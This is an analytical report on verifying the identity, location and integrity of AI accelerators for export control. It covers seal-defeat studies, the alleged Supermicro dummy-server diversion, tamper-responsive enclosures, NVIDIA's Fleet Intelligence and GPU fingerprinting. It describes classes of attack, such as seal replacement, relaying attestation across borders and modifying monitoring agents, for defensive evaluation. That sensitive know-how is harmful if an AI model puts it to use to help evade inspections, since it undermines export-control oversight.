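These times are for one well-practiced person working alone with tools and materials that almost anyone can get. They don't include practice time, which was often much longer than the time spent devising the attack.

The designs ranged from simple mechanical seals to sophisticated electronic ones. Johnston and Warner report in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* that more than half were in use for critical purposes, and that 19%, about 46 designs, had a role in nuclear safeguards. Johnston wrote in 2006 that the team had not yet seen a seal that required a high-tech attack, even among those for nuclear use.

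The price of a seal had little to do with how long it took to defeat. The most expensive design cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but the correlation between price and attack time was only 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation in time. On average, each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds. These figures are a crude summary, because prices ranged so widely that a few very expensive seals can largely determine the fitted straight line. Price is a poor guide to security, but some expensive seals may still be much better than others.

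### How strong the evidence is

The team counted a seal as defeated when an attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure that the seal's users followed in the field. If the seal had no particular user, the team followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, if there was none, devised a typical one. The evidence that the attacks worked varied a great deal:

| How the team knew that the attack worked | Share of the 393 attacks |
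|---|---|
| Users or inspectors failed to detect it in a blind or double-blind test | 7% |
| Users or inspectors failed to detect it in a less formal test | 7% |
| Users or inspectors saw a demonstration and agreed that it would work | 22% |
| A briefing convinced the users | 30% |
| The team relied on its own experience | 34% |

Users or inspectors looked for the tampering and missed it in only 14% of cases, or about 55 attacks. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argues that very realistic tests are probably unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap. He adds that clients will rarely pay for rigorous tests, which are expensive and tend to make security managers uncomfortable by proving that the weakness is real.

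This is a fair defense of the general finding, because if an attack costs 9 cents to repeat, a cheat can practice until the result looks right. But it is weaker support for the claim that all 244 designs would fail against an inspector who knew what to look for.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* describes the project's first 79 designs, none of which used power. By the time of Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, the project had grown to 94 designs, and the team had defeated all of them. Of these, 28 were adhesive tapes, while only two were passive fiber-optic seals and three were electronic, so the results at that stage for the types that nuclear inspectors rely on most came from very few designs. The 132 attacks the team had demonstrated by then took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes and cost between 15 cents and $750.

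Johnston's summaries don't name the products or describe how to defeat them. That keeps the methods from thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results or learning whether the IAEA's metal cap or the Cobra seal was among the 46 safeguards designs. The figures are 20 years old, so they don't cover the IAEA's newest seals. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found that hardly any of the seals on the market at the time appeared to have been designed with disarmament in mind.

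For the inspector who comes back to the server after a year, the 43 seconds matter less than the findings that the attacks needed no special laboratory and that inspectors didn't notice them in the cases the team tested. A thief at a truck stop may have only a minute, but the holder has twelve months, so a seal that takes two hours to defeat is hardly better than one that takes three seconds.

### Four classes of defeat

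Johnston's team identified at least 105 types of attack on seals and sorted most of them into ten categories. For an inspector, it is more useful to group them by what the cheat does and what might give the cheat away:

| Class | What the cheat does | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening and repair | Opens the genuine seal without damage, or hides the damage afterwards | Close examination for traces of that kind of attack |
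| Replacement | Fits another seal that looks like the original | A feature that is hard to copy and a reliable record of it |
| Going around the seal | Enters the container another way, or makes sure that the seal never protected it | Examining the whole container and watching someone seal it |
| Attacking the check | Changes the records, tampers with the reader, or deceives or recruits the inspector | Independent control of records, readers and staff |

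Replacing a seal is often easier than its manufacturer would admit. A cheat can steal blank seals from the factory, bribe someone there to make a duplicate, or build a copy from spare or used parts. Johnston and Warner point out that the copy usually only has to look similar to the original and appear to do the same job. Some cheats could even fit a different type of seal with the right serial number, which works if the inspector reads only the number.

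A cheat can compromise a seal before it is closed. One way is to plant a defect in the seal during manufacture, shipping or storage and exploit it later. Another is to sabotage the sealing, for example by applying the wrong seal or leaving the door open when the seal goes on. The holder is well placed to do this because they usually own the container and may help to seal it.

For electronic seals, Johnston and Warner add attacks on the display and on the messages between the seal and its reader. But they say defeating a seal mostly means fooling people, and Johnston thinks this is true even when an automated reader examines the seal. Someone still has to bring the right reader, believe what it shows and act on an alarm.

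Even experts are not good at detecting tampering. At a 2006 conference on seals, a student from Johnston's team used only simple methods to tamper with some consumer packages, and 71 tamper-detection specialists tried to identify which ones. Statistically, they did no better than guessing. The test used packaging rather than seals on equipment, so it doesn't give an error rate for nuclear inspectors, but it suggests that general experience is a poor substitute for knowing what a particular attack looks like.

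### Voting machines in New Jersey

Andrew Appel, a Princeton University computer scientist with no practice in defeating seals, got a similar result. He became interested in seals in 2004, when he watched poll workers at his local polling place close ballot cartridges with numbered plastic straps. The workers were supposed to write the numbers on an official report. Dozens of these reports later became available through a public records request, and Appel writes in Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008* that the workers had forgotten to record the numbers about half the time, so there was nothing to check those seals against.

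Appel later served as an expert witness in a lawsuit over the security of New Jersey's voting machines. After he submitted a report to the court in 2008, the judge asked the state how it would protect the machines from tampering. The state's answer was to use more seals, according to Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*. Each machine already had a plastic strap, and for the November election officials added three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a cap over a screw.

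All of these seals belonged to the general types that the Los Alamos team had defeated. Until then, Appel had only read about such attacks. According to his account on the blog Freedom to Tinker, he got samples and defeated every one of them after about a day of thinking and experimenting. He reported this to the court in December. In January 2009, according to the same blog, the state told the court that it was replacing all of those seals.

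Appel himself judged that his attacks left no signs, as the Los Alamos team did for about a third of its attacks. He did not test them on poll workers who were looking for tampering. Still, workers who often fail to write down a number are unlikely to notice small marks on tape. Avi Rubin, another computer security researcher, studied the tape on voting machines and believed he had learned to tell whether someone had peeled it off. Rubin recalls in Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* that this took great effort and concentration, and that the election judges he watched were less careful.

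Appel published a full account in 2011. In its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011), he concludes that seals are usually easy to defeat because of how manufacturers make them and how officials use them. How well a seal works depends on the rules for applying and inspecting it. In Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), he argues that the public and the political parties would need to know those rules, debate them, and send witnesses trained to recognize tampering with those particular seals. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this, and he was not sure it was practical.

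That kind of openness conflicts with the Los Alamos team's practice of keeping its methods private. In an election, publishing the methods could help a stranger who had never thought of attacking a seal. But a government under inspection can buy samples and work out the attacks in its own laboratory, so secrecy would mainly keep the information from people who could use it to improve inspections. Johnston himself advises assuming that the adversary understands the hardware and the security strategy.

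### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The dummy AI server case involved labels rather than seals, but the alleged methods belong to the same classes. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants sent servers worth at least $510 million to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. When Super Micro audited its customer that August, the defendants allegedly staged the dummy servers for the auditors.

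Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again for a US Department of Commerce inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates to December 2025. Prosecutors allege that before the inspection, Ting-Wei Sun and a broker unboxed the replicas, used the hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked everything in the manufacturer's own boxes. AsiaOne reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer who came to inspect them.

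Prosecutors also describe attacks on the people and records that the checks rely on. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the co-founder of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked at its Taiwan office, allegedly worked to remove holds that the company's compliance staff had placed on shipments. Chang allegedly helped control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data center space for all the servers. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors allege that an auditor who should have been inspecting a site was being entertained elsewhere at the customer's expense.

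The Commerce Department presumably wanted to test the third of the four claims about an object, that these particular servers were in this particular place, but the stickers could not establish that. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that anyone sent the chips a challenge, which would have tested whether the response came from a valid key, and perhaps from the right chip. There is also no mention of a seal that could have shown whether someone had opened a server.

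A challenge would have caught these replicas because they didn't work, but it might not have caught a better-prepared holder who had set up a relay to the real servers in China.

A better choice than the stickers would have been a tag that breaks when lifted, attached to the board that holds the accelerators and photographed for reference before the servers left the factory. The holder would then have had to copy thousands of tags or leave thousands of valuable boards in the warehouse. But an inspector would have had to open the cases to see the tags.

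A factory seal on each case would have let the inspector check the servers without opening them, if the factory had recorded what was inside. To use replicas, the holder would have had to copy the seals or move the real ones over from the servers.

But an ordinary seal would probably have added little. At the median figures from Los Alamos, one practiced person could defeat 1,000 seals of one design in about 12 hours, using about $90 in supplies plus the original tools. Even a much better seal would not have helped if the holder had chosen the auditor.

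Sun pleaded guilty to counts including conspiracies to defraud the United States and obstruct justice, and Constantin reports that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Super Micro's board said in August that its own investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but the company has received a federal grand jury subpoena. Taiwan also indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

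### Do the proposed remedies work?

Johnston complains that users who learn about these defeats tend either to deny them or to decide that seals are useless, although nobody expects a lock or a safe to be perfect. He and others have proposed several improvements, but there is much less evidence for them than for the attacks.

The cheapest countermeasure is to train inspectors with samples of attacked seals, so they recognize the traces each likely attack leaves. Johnston's team judged that 60% of its attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. These more often involved changing how people install and inspect a seal than changing the seal itself. The team judged that another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were more difficult or expensive, and that the remaining 13% had no practical countermeasure.

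These percentages are expert judgments and don't measure how often trained inspectors catch a cheat. Johnston says clients rarely pay to test countermeasures rigorously. Rubin's experience with the tape suggests that a careful person can learn to recognize at least one kind of attack. Professional inspectors who examine the same few seals all year should find this easier than poll workers. But Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) report in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* that users almost never adopt even simple changes that would make a seal much more effective.

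Johnston's team also proposed seals that erase a secret when someone opens the container, such as the Time Trap, and built more than 20 prototypes. Unlike with ordinary seals, an inspector has to report the secret or a code based on it, so a lazy or bribed inspector can't just claim to have checked. But Johnston and Warner acknowledge that the designs raise new problems, including battery life and false alarms. Johnston also expects that it will always be possible to defeat any seal, presumably including these. Their summaries give attack times for the 244 existing designs but none for the prototypes, so there is no comparable evidence that the new seals are harder to defeat.

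Another defense is to put several different seals on one container, so that a cheat has to master several attacks and avoid mistakes in all of them. New Jersey tried this with four types of seal, and Appel needed about a day to defeat them all. Combining seals would work better if each one were hard to defeat and an inspector examined every one properly. If they are all easy, the extra seals add little time, since four attacks at the median time would take less than three minutes. They also give inspectors more numbers to record and more marks to look for, when poll workers were already forgetting half the numbers for a single strap. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) lists seals among the nuclear safeguards most at risk of becoming security theater, measures that look protective without providing much security.

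A holder who has to defeat hundreds of seals has more chances to make a mistake, but the inspector's chances of noticing each defeat are probably not independent. If they were independent and each was 1%, a holder who defeated 300 seals would escape notice only about 5% of the time. But an inspector who doesn't know what an attack looks like will miss the 300th for the same reason as the first, and the holder gets better with practice. The Los Alamos figures concern attacks on individual seals, so they don't show how likely a holder is to defeat hundreds without being noticed.

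The alleged server scheme involved thousands of replicas and ran for about two years. The evidence prosecutors have made public includes surveillance footage and the group's encrypted messages. They have not publicly cited a badly placed sticker.

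## Enclosures that lose their key when opened

A seal works only if an inspector notices the damage, and inspectors often miss it. Checking a signature doesn't require that judgment, but an ordinary chip can still produce valid signatures after someone opens the box around it. If the enclosure loses its signing key when opened, an inspector can detect the opening by checking a signature. The inspector closes the box and records its public key. If the box can still sign a new random number a year later, that is evidence that nobody has opened it since.

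A surviving key is good evidence that a box is unopened only if opening the box always destroys the key and nobody has a copy. Designers can tie a key to a box in two main ways. A battery-powered sensor can monitor the box and erase a stored key when it detects an intrusion. Or the device can calculate the key from the box's own physical variation each time it starts, so that a damaged box produces the wrong key.

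### Meshes that erase the key

Banks and governments keep important keys in hardware security modules, small computers that store and use the keys and destroy them if someone breaks in. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes two of the best protected modules.

IBM wraps the circuit board of its 4765 module in a plastic envelope and covers the envelope with hard resin. Fine conductive tracks zigzag through four layers of the envelope, at most 0.3 mm apart in the most sensitive layer. A circuit inside constantly measures their resistance, which changes if a drill cuts a track. The layout differs from module to module, so an attacker who dissects one module does not learn where the tracks run in another.

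HP's Atalla module is simpler. The tracks in its two covers form a single loop. They are 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, and their layout does not vary. Prying the covers apart also breaks electrical contacts with the board.

Both modules store their keys in memory that needs constant power, so they can erase the keys almost at once. Detecting the intrusion probably takes longer, but manufacturers rarely publish details of how their sensors work.

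The US government certifies such modules under the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four levels, like its predecessor, FIPS 140-2. From level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its keys (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, *Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021). Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction. The module must also protect itself when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, since an attacker could use extreme conditions to disable a sensor or cause errors.

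IBM's and HP's modules both reached level 4 under the older standard, despite their very different meshes. HP's module has certificates for levels 3 and 4, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could find between the two versions was that the level 4 version also erases its keys outside a set temperature range.

These modules have a good public record, but the evidence is limited. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating and knew of no public break of any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM module. They were unsure how well the current devices would resist an attack by a government. Simpler products have done worse, and Staat and colleagues cite researchers who used needles to get past the protection of two payment terminals.

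The battery causes most of the practical trouble. It has to power the sensor from the factory until the end of the module's life, including during shipping. If it runs out, the keys are lost and nobody can tell whether someone opened the module. Manufacturers therefore typically ship such modules by priority delivery, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating temperature of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765.

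Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a battery also limits the sensor, because a circuit with so little power cannot make very sensitive measurements. They recommend enclosures that work as PUFs instead.

### A key measured from the foil

Immler and colleagues built two versions of such an enclosure. The first, B-TREPID (2018), was an envelope that needed a special manufacturing process. The second was a pair of covers for the top and bottom of a circuit board. An ordinary maker of flexible circuits can produce these covers. The team tested 115 of the top covers.

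Each cover is 14 cm square and about a quarter of a millimeter thick. An insulator separates a layer of 16 transmitting electrodes from a layer of 16 receiving electrodes. Each of the 256 points where two electrodes cross acts as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. How much it stores depends on the exact width, thickness and roughness of the electrodes, which nobody controls precisely.

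Each capacitor has a capacitance of about 50 picofarads. The circuit compares neighboring capacitors in pairs, because temperature and uneven manufacturing across the sheet affect neighbors in much the same way. The 128 resulting differences are typically about 0.03 picofarads, less than a thousandth of the full capacitance.

When the device starts, it goes through these steps:

1. The circuit under the cover checks every electrode for breaks and short circuits.
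2. It measures the 128 differences, ten times each to reduce noise, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
3. It sorts each difference into one of 40 intervals and corrects the remaining errors with helper data, much as an SRAM PUF does.
4. It derives a key from the result and uses the key to decrypt the device's secrets.
5. While the device runs, the circuit keeps measuring the cover and erases the decrypted secrets if it detects an intrusion.

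When the power is off, the device holds no readable key and needs no battery. The cover is meant to be fragile, unlike an SRAM PUF, which still works after an attacker has ground away most of the chip.

The tracks are 0.1 mm wide and 0.1 mm apart, so a hole of 0.3 mm always cuts at least one electrode in each layer. A cut transmitting electrode spoils 16 differences and a cut receiving electrode spoils eight. One difference belongs to both, so the hole spoils at least:

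16 + 8 − 1 = 23 of the 128 values

An attacker's best guess at a value is right about once in 11 tries, so each value holds 3.46 bits. The cover's 128 values together hold about 443 bits, and the hole destroys 23 values, or about 80 bits. An attacker who read all the other values would still have to guess those 23. In one test, a single 0.3 mm hole changed 47 values.

A 0.2 mm hole always cuts at least one electrode, while a 0.1 mm hole may miss them all. The team argues that such small holes are of little use to an attacker, because a 0.3 mm drill bit reaches only about 4.5 mm and the outside of the cover is 7.4 mm above the board. The shafts of probing needles are also often 0.5 mm thick, too wide to fit through such a hole.

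The 80-bit figure probably overestimates the attacker's work. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) developed stronger error correction for the same covers and claimed 100 bits of security. Three years later, *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* put that scheme's security at 69 bits or less. The scheme sorts each value into eight intervals, so a value holds at most three bits, and 23 missing values hold at most 69. The helper data and the error correction reduce the figure further.

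The difference matters if the holder has a data center, because 10,000 accelerators each testing 10 billion keys a second would take about 380 years to try 2⁸⁰ keys but 68 days to try 2⁶⁹. According to the same analysis, 128-bit security needs at least 459 values per cover with eight intervals, while about 1,400 would be enough with four. Smaller tracks could provide that many values.

### Listening to the whole box

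A foil has to fit closely around a circuit board, which is difficult for something as large as a server. In a method they called anti-tamper radio, Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside the metal case and measured how radio waves travel between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the signal at the receiver.

The team tested it for ten days on a working Dell server whose processors switched between idle and full load about every three hours. A robot lowered a 1 mm thick metal needle 40 mm into the case through holes in the lid, while the equipment measured 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. Before the test, the team recorded the server's normal behavior and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

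With the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. The needle could enter the case at 170 positions, but the team left out 53, nearly all in areas that the antennas covered poorly. A real server would need more antennas there.

An attacker might also use a plastic needle that carries only a very thin wire, which the team did not test. The radio's speed also matters. A single measurement took about a quarter of a second with the laboratory equipment and 0.7 seconds with the cheap chips, and the team averaged ten measurements at a time.

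Anti-tamper radio still needs a battery because it erases a stored key rather than generating one. The device must treat even a brief power failure as a break-in. Staat and colleagues say the radio signal could in principle serve as a PUF, but someone would first have to determine how much of it an attacker cannot predict.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes the paths of the radio waves. The team inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. Using the full 7 GHz range of frequencies, the system detected every insertion. But radio regulations may not allow such a wide range, so the team also tried a band of only 20 MHz, in which a running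 fan became a serious problem:

| Reflectors | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random setting | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random setting | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random setting | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

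Tuning the reflectors removed most of the fan's effect, but the system still missed about one needle in five. Even a false alarm rate of 2.4% is far too high for a device that destroys its own keys, because at one measurement a second it would erase them within about a minute.

The reflectors also help against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the needle's effect. The attacker has to know how the needle changes the radio waves, perhaps from tests on an identical computer. If the device keeps its reflector settings secret, the attacker can cancel only the average effect. In the team's simulation of this case, the system missed fewer than 10% of the needles at the frequencies where the reflectors worked best.

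Reflectors could also let an inspector check a whole room from far away. The inspector would send a random reflector setting as a challenge, and equipment in the room would return the radio measurement as the response. Tobisch and others have proposed protocols of this kind. The room serves the same purpose as Pappu's glass-filled token, and the scheme is likewise vulnerable if a holder can learn to predict the responses. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues leave open whether their reflectors make prediction hard enough.

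### Moving meshes and materials that remember

Fine meshes are difficult to make, so Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can’t Touch This*, propose spinning a coarser one around the module. Staat and colleagues give the speed as more than 500 revolutions per minute. An attacker would have to drill through the moving mesh or stop it first. Ordinary motion sensors can detect an attempt to stop it, according to Götte and Scheuermann's earlier report, *Inerial HSMs Thwart Advanced Physical Attacks* (2021).

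*Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) suggests building shape-memory materials into chip packages. Tampering would permanently change the material's shape, without needing power. On its own, such a material is only a seal, because someone still has to inspect it. The change would affect a signature only if it destroyed the signing key.

### Repairing the hole

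An attacker who can repair the foil well enough gets the key back. Immler and colleagues tested this by drilling a 5 mm hole, holding a probe over the chip underneath, and reconnecting the four severed electrodes with very thin copper wire. The repaired cover still had 18 wrong values, amounting to about 62 bits. They had made the repair easier by fixing the inner layer before mounting the cover, which a real attacker could not do.

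After the team repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only eight values were wrong. Correcting them would mean guessing about 28 bits, which an ordinary computer can do. The team did not know how anyone could reach the secrets through such a small hole, but acknowledged that the result showed the limits of a cover made with standard technology.

Both repairs were exposed by a second measurement, which records each capacitor's full value instead of the small differences between neighbors. But this measurement can only raise an alarm and does not contribute to the key, so an attacker who disabled the alarm would not have to guess anything. Immler and colleagues expect disabling it to be hard because the alarm logic is inside a complex chip, and they may include the second measurement in the key later.

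They lacked the tools to test patching a hole with a piece cut from another cover, but a national laboratory would probably have them.

### Telling an intruder from a hot day

An enclosure has to react to small changes to detect intruders, but this sensitivity may also make it lose its key on a hot day. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and 60 °C. To tolerate the drift they measured, they widened the intervals, which cut the average information per value from 5.2 bits to about 4.2. After repeated heating in dry and humid air, most values returned almost exactly to their starting points, except in the loose flaps at the edges.

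The tolerance helps an attacker most at the temperature used for enrollment. The cover's measurements have not drifted at that temperature, so all of the error correction is available to fix the errors that drilling causes.

The obvious remedy for slow changes that exceed the tolerance is to enroll the cover again or gradually update the radio's reference measurement, but either could help an attacker. If the foil's key only unlocks a stored signing key, someone who can trigger a new enrollment while the device is running could tie the old signing key to a damaged foil. If the reference is updated gradually, an intruder could make a series of changes, each small enough for an update to absorb. Staat and colleagues say that such attacks need more study.

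An inspector who finds that a box has lost its key cannot tell whether heat, wear or an intruder caused the loss, just as with a dead battery in an electronic seal. Repairs are also a problem, because Immler and colleagues designed their enclosure so that not even its owner can open it for maintenance. AI servers need regular repairs, so an inspector would often have to watch a box being opened and enroll a new one.

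### Stealing the key while the box is closed

While the device is using the key, a wrong measurement no longer protects it, so the enclosure, like a battery-powered mesh, has to detect an intruder in time to erase the key. Measuring the whole cover once takes about 40 milliseconds, much less time than drilling through it. The device also needs enough stored energy to finish erasing its secrets if the attacker cuts the power.

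Some attacks leave the box intact. The blog post *Hacking the “unhackable” chips* describes research in which attackers aimed radio waves at shielded devices and studied the reflections, for example through a power cable. Immler and colleagues protect their module with shielding and power-line filters but did not test this attack.

A good enclosure around a server's processor and memory would make a physical attack like TEE.fail much harder, but it would not stop a software attack like the one on AMD's processors.

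### Closing the box around the wrong thing

An intact foil, like an unbroken seal, does not show what was in the box when it was closed. Immler and colleagues combine the foil's key with one from a chip inside the box, so a signature requires both. But that chip is the small controller that measures the foil, and it would still sign if the accelerators in the box were dummies.

Before closing the box, the inspector could have each accelerator sign a challenge. The controller could then repeat the check over wires inside the box, so that its signature would cover the accelerators as well as the foil. This works best if the manufacturer builds the controller in. Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers may find it easier to separate an added part from the accelerator, although an enclosure around both could help.

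Nor does an enclosure prevent a relay, since the holder could move the whole box to another city intact.

An enclosure also cannot protect against anything done before it was closed. If the holder had already copied the accelerators' keys, the copies would work outside the box. If someone had hidden a probe in the server before the first radio measurement, that reference measurement would include the probe, and removing the probe would set off the alarm.

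Using a new key for the enclosure removes one of these risks, because the key does not exist until the device first measures the foil. But the controller's firmware handles that key, and malicious firmware could send out a copy during enrollment. Staat and colleagues assume that enrollment starts from a state known to be legitimate. For the inspector's server, that means examining the hardware and checking the firmware before closing the lid, somewhere the holder cannot interfere.

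## Identifying GPUs already in data centers

The GPUs already running in data centers have no enclosures of this kind. To identify one, an inspector has to use either the identity the factory gave it or its silicon fingerprint, the small differences between its silicon and that of other chips. Operators use factory identities every day, but silicon fingerprints are still at the research stage.

### Identities from the factory

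NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs contain a signing key. Chip makers also commonly burn a number called an electronic chip ID into their chips. It typically records the production batch, the silicon wafer and the chip's position on it, so that the maker can trace faults. Combined with sales records, the number could also show who bought the chip.

A GPU's ID number isn't secret, so on its own it is not much better than a label. The operator's computer reads the number from the chip and passes it on, and software on that computer could substitute another chip's number. Attestation makes this harder because anyone claiming another GPU's identity would also need a signature made with that GPU's key.

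### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA says customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

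Fleet Intelligence started in 2025 as an optional service for monitoring power use, temperature and faults. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to join to become official NVIDIA partners. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the later announcement gives no start date or list of GPU models.

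NVIDIA describes an identity check that works like this:

1. The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server.
2. The agent asks each GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration, signed with a key that NVIDIA has certified.
3. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The service repeats the check every day, or whenever the operator asks.

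NVIDIA's attestation results don't include location, so the software estimates it by timing messages between the customer's systems and NVIDIA's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware. PC Guide compares the accuracy to that of guessing a location from an internet address. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that this kind of timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That would be enough to tell whether a GPU is in Malaysia or China, but not which of several nearby data centers it is in.

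The tool also displays a "compute zone" for each server. NVIDIA's *Inventory*, a page of the user guide, explains that the agent supplies this label and the operator chooses it when enrolling the agent, so it isn't independent evidence of the server's location.

### What a dishonest operator could still do

Like any challenge, the identity check would probably have exposed the dummy servers in the warehouse. It would also make it harder for an operator to hide the sale of genuine GPUs it had lost contact with. NVIDIA could compare the GPUs that report with the GPUs it sold and see which are missing, although an operator could explain a few of them as broken or under repair.

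An operator who stays in contact with the smuggled GPUs has a better chance of hiding their location, because a server in Malaysia could run the agent and relay its requests to GPUs in China. Whether timing would reveal the relay depends on what NVIDIA measures. The relay adds some delay if NVIDIA measures the time until a GPU's signature arrives, but timing only the server's reply shows where the server is.

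Older GPUs are easier to fake. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, part of the tool's documentation, states that attestation works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. The tool can monitor older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, but without attestation, so the only evidence is what the agent reports. NVIDIA publishes the agent's code so that customers can check what data it collects, and an operator could modify that code to report invented GPUs.

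Fleet Intelligence's attestation also applies only to systems that are not in confidential computing mode. The agent therefore lacks that mode's protection from the operator, who can change what the agent sends even though the GPU's own signature remains valid.

Finally, a GPU can be where it should be while a customer in China rents it over the internet. The Department of Commerce issued separate rules on remote access in November. They require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

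The tool still makes smuggling harder. A smuggler who once needed a hair dryer would have to keep stolen GPUs online and run a relay across a border every day for years, and any interruption could attract attention. This would hinder careless or ordinary smugglers much more than a capable operator who plans for it. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites, and its chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee three days after the announcement that no company alone can stop smuggling (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

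### Recognizing a GPU by its timing

A fingerprint measured from the silicon might help identify a GPU that has no attestation, or whose holder may have extracted its key. The idea comes partly from web tracking. *DrawnApart* (Laor et al., 2022) showed that a web page can distinguish computers with identical hardware and software by measuring small speed differences between the processing units in their GPUs.

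In a test on more than 2,500 devices over several months, adding the GPU fingerprint to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%. This suggests that the differences between GPUs last for a while, but the tracker still lost devices eventually, which an advertiser can accept. The users were also not trying to imitate one another's GPUs, so the test did not measure how well the fingerprint resists imitation.

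Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, adapted a later browser method for data-center GPUs. An H200 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, blocks of circuits that run parts of a program in parallel. The fingerprinting program makes these blocks race to a shared counter. Each block waits briefly, adds 1 to the counter, and records the counter's previous value. The first block to arrive records 0, the next records 1, and so on.

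Suppose three blocks arrive in the order B, A, C on one GPU and A, B, C on another. The first GPU records 1, 0, 2 for blocks A, B and C, and the second records 0, 1, 2. The program repeats the race many times, and the combined list of numbers is the fingerprint. The verifier compares two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers.

The verifier's challenge is a number called a seed, which determines how long each block waits and which of its threads takes part. A thread is one of the many small sequences of instructions a block can run. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so the holder cannot replay an old one, but the verifier must already have enrolled the GPU with that seed.

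Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. They used eight of each set of ten runs for enrollment and the other two for testing. The software then looked for the enrolled fingerprint closest to each test run:

| Test runs used | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
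| The better match of two | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so the GPUs differ in ways software can measure. In another test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds also gave clearly different fingerprints.

### Why 100% is not yet authentication

Tee and Happel had enrolled all 24 GPUs, and their software always chose the closest match, so it would have matched a 25th GPU to one of the 24. An inspector who wants to know whether a GPU is the enrolled one needs a threshold for how close the match must be and an estimate of how often a different GPU would pass, and the test provides neither. Setting a threshold may be difficult, because runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot.

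The confidence intervals also give little information about other GPUs, because all the runs came from the same 24. Those GPUs form 276 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 were too similar to tell apart, a set of 24 GPUs would have about a 97% chance of containing no such pair. A site with 10,000 GPUs has about 50 million pairs, so about 5,000 would be too similar to tell apart.

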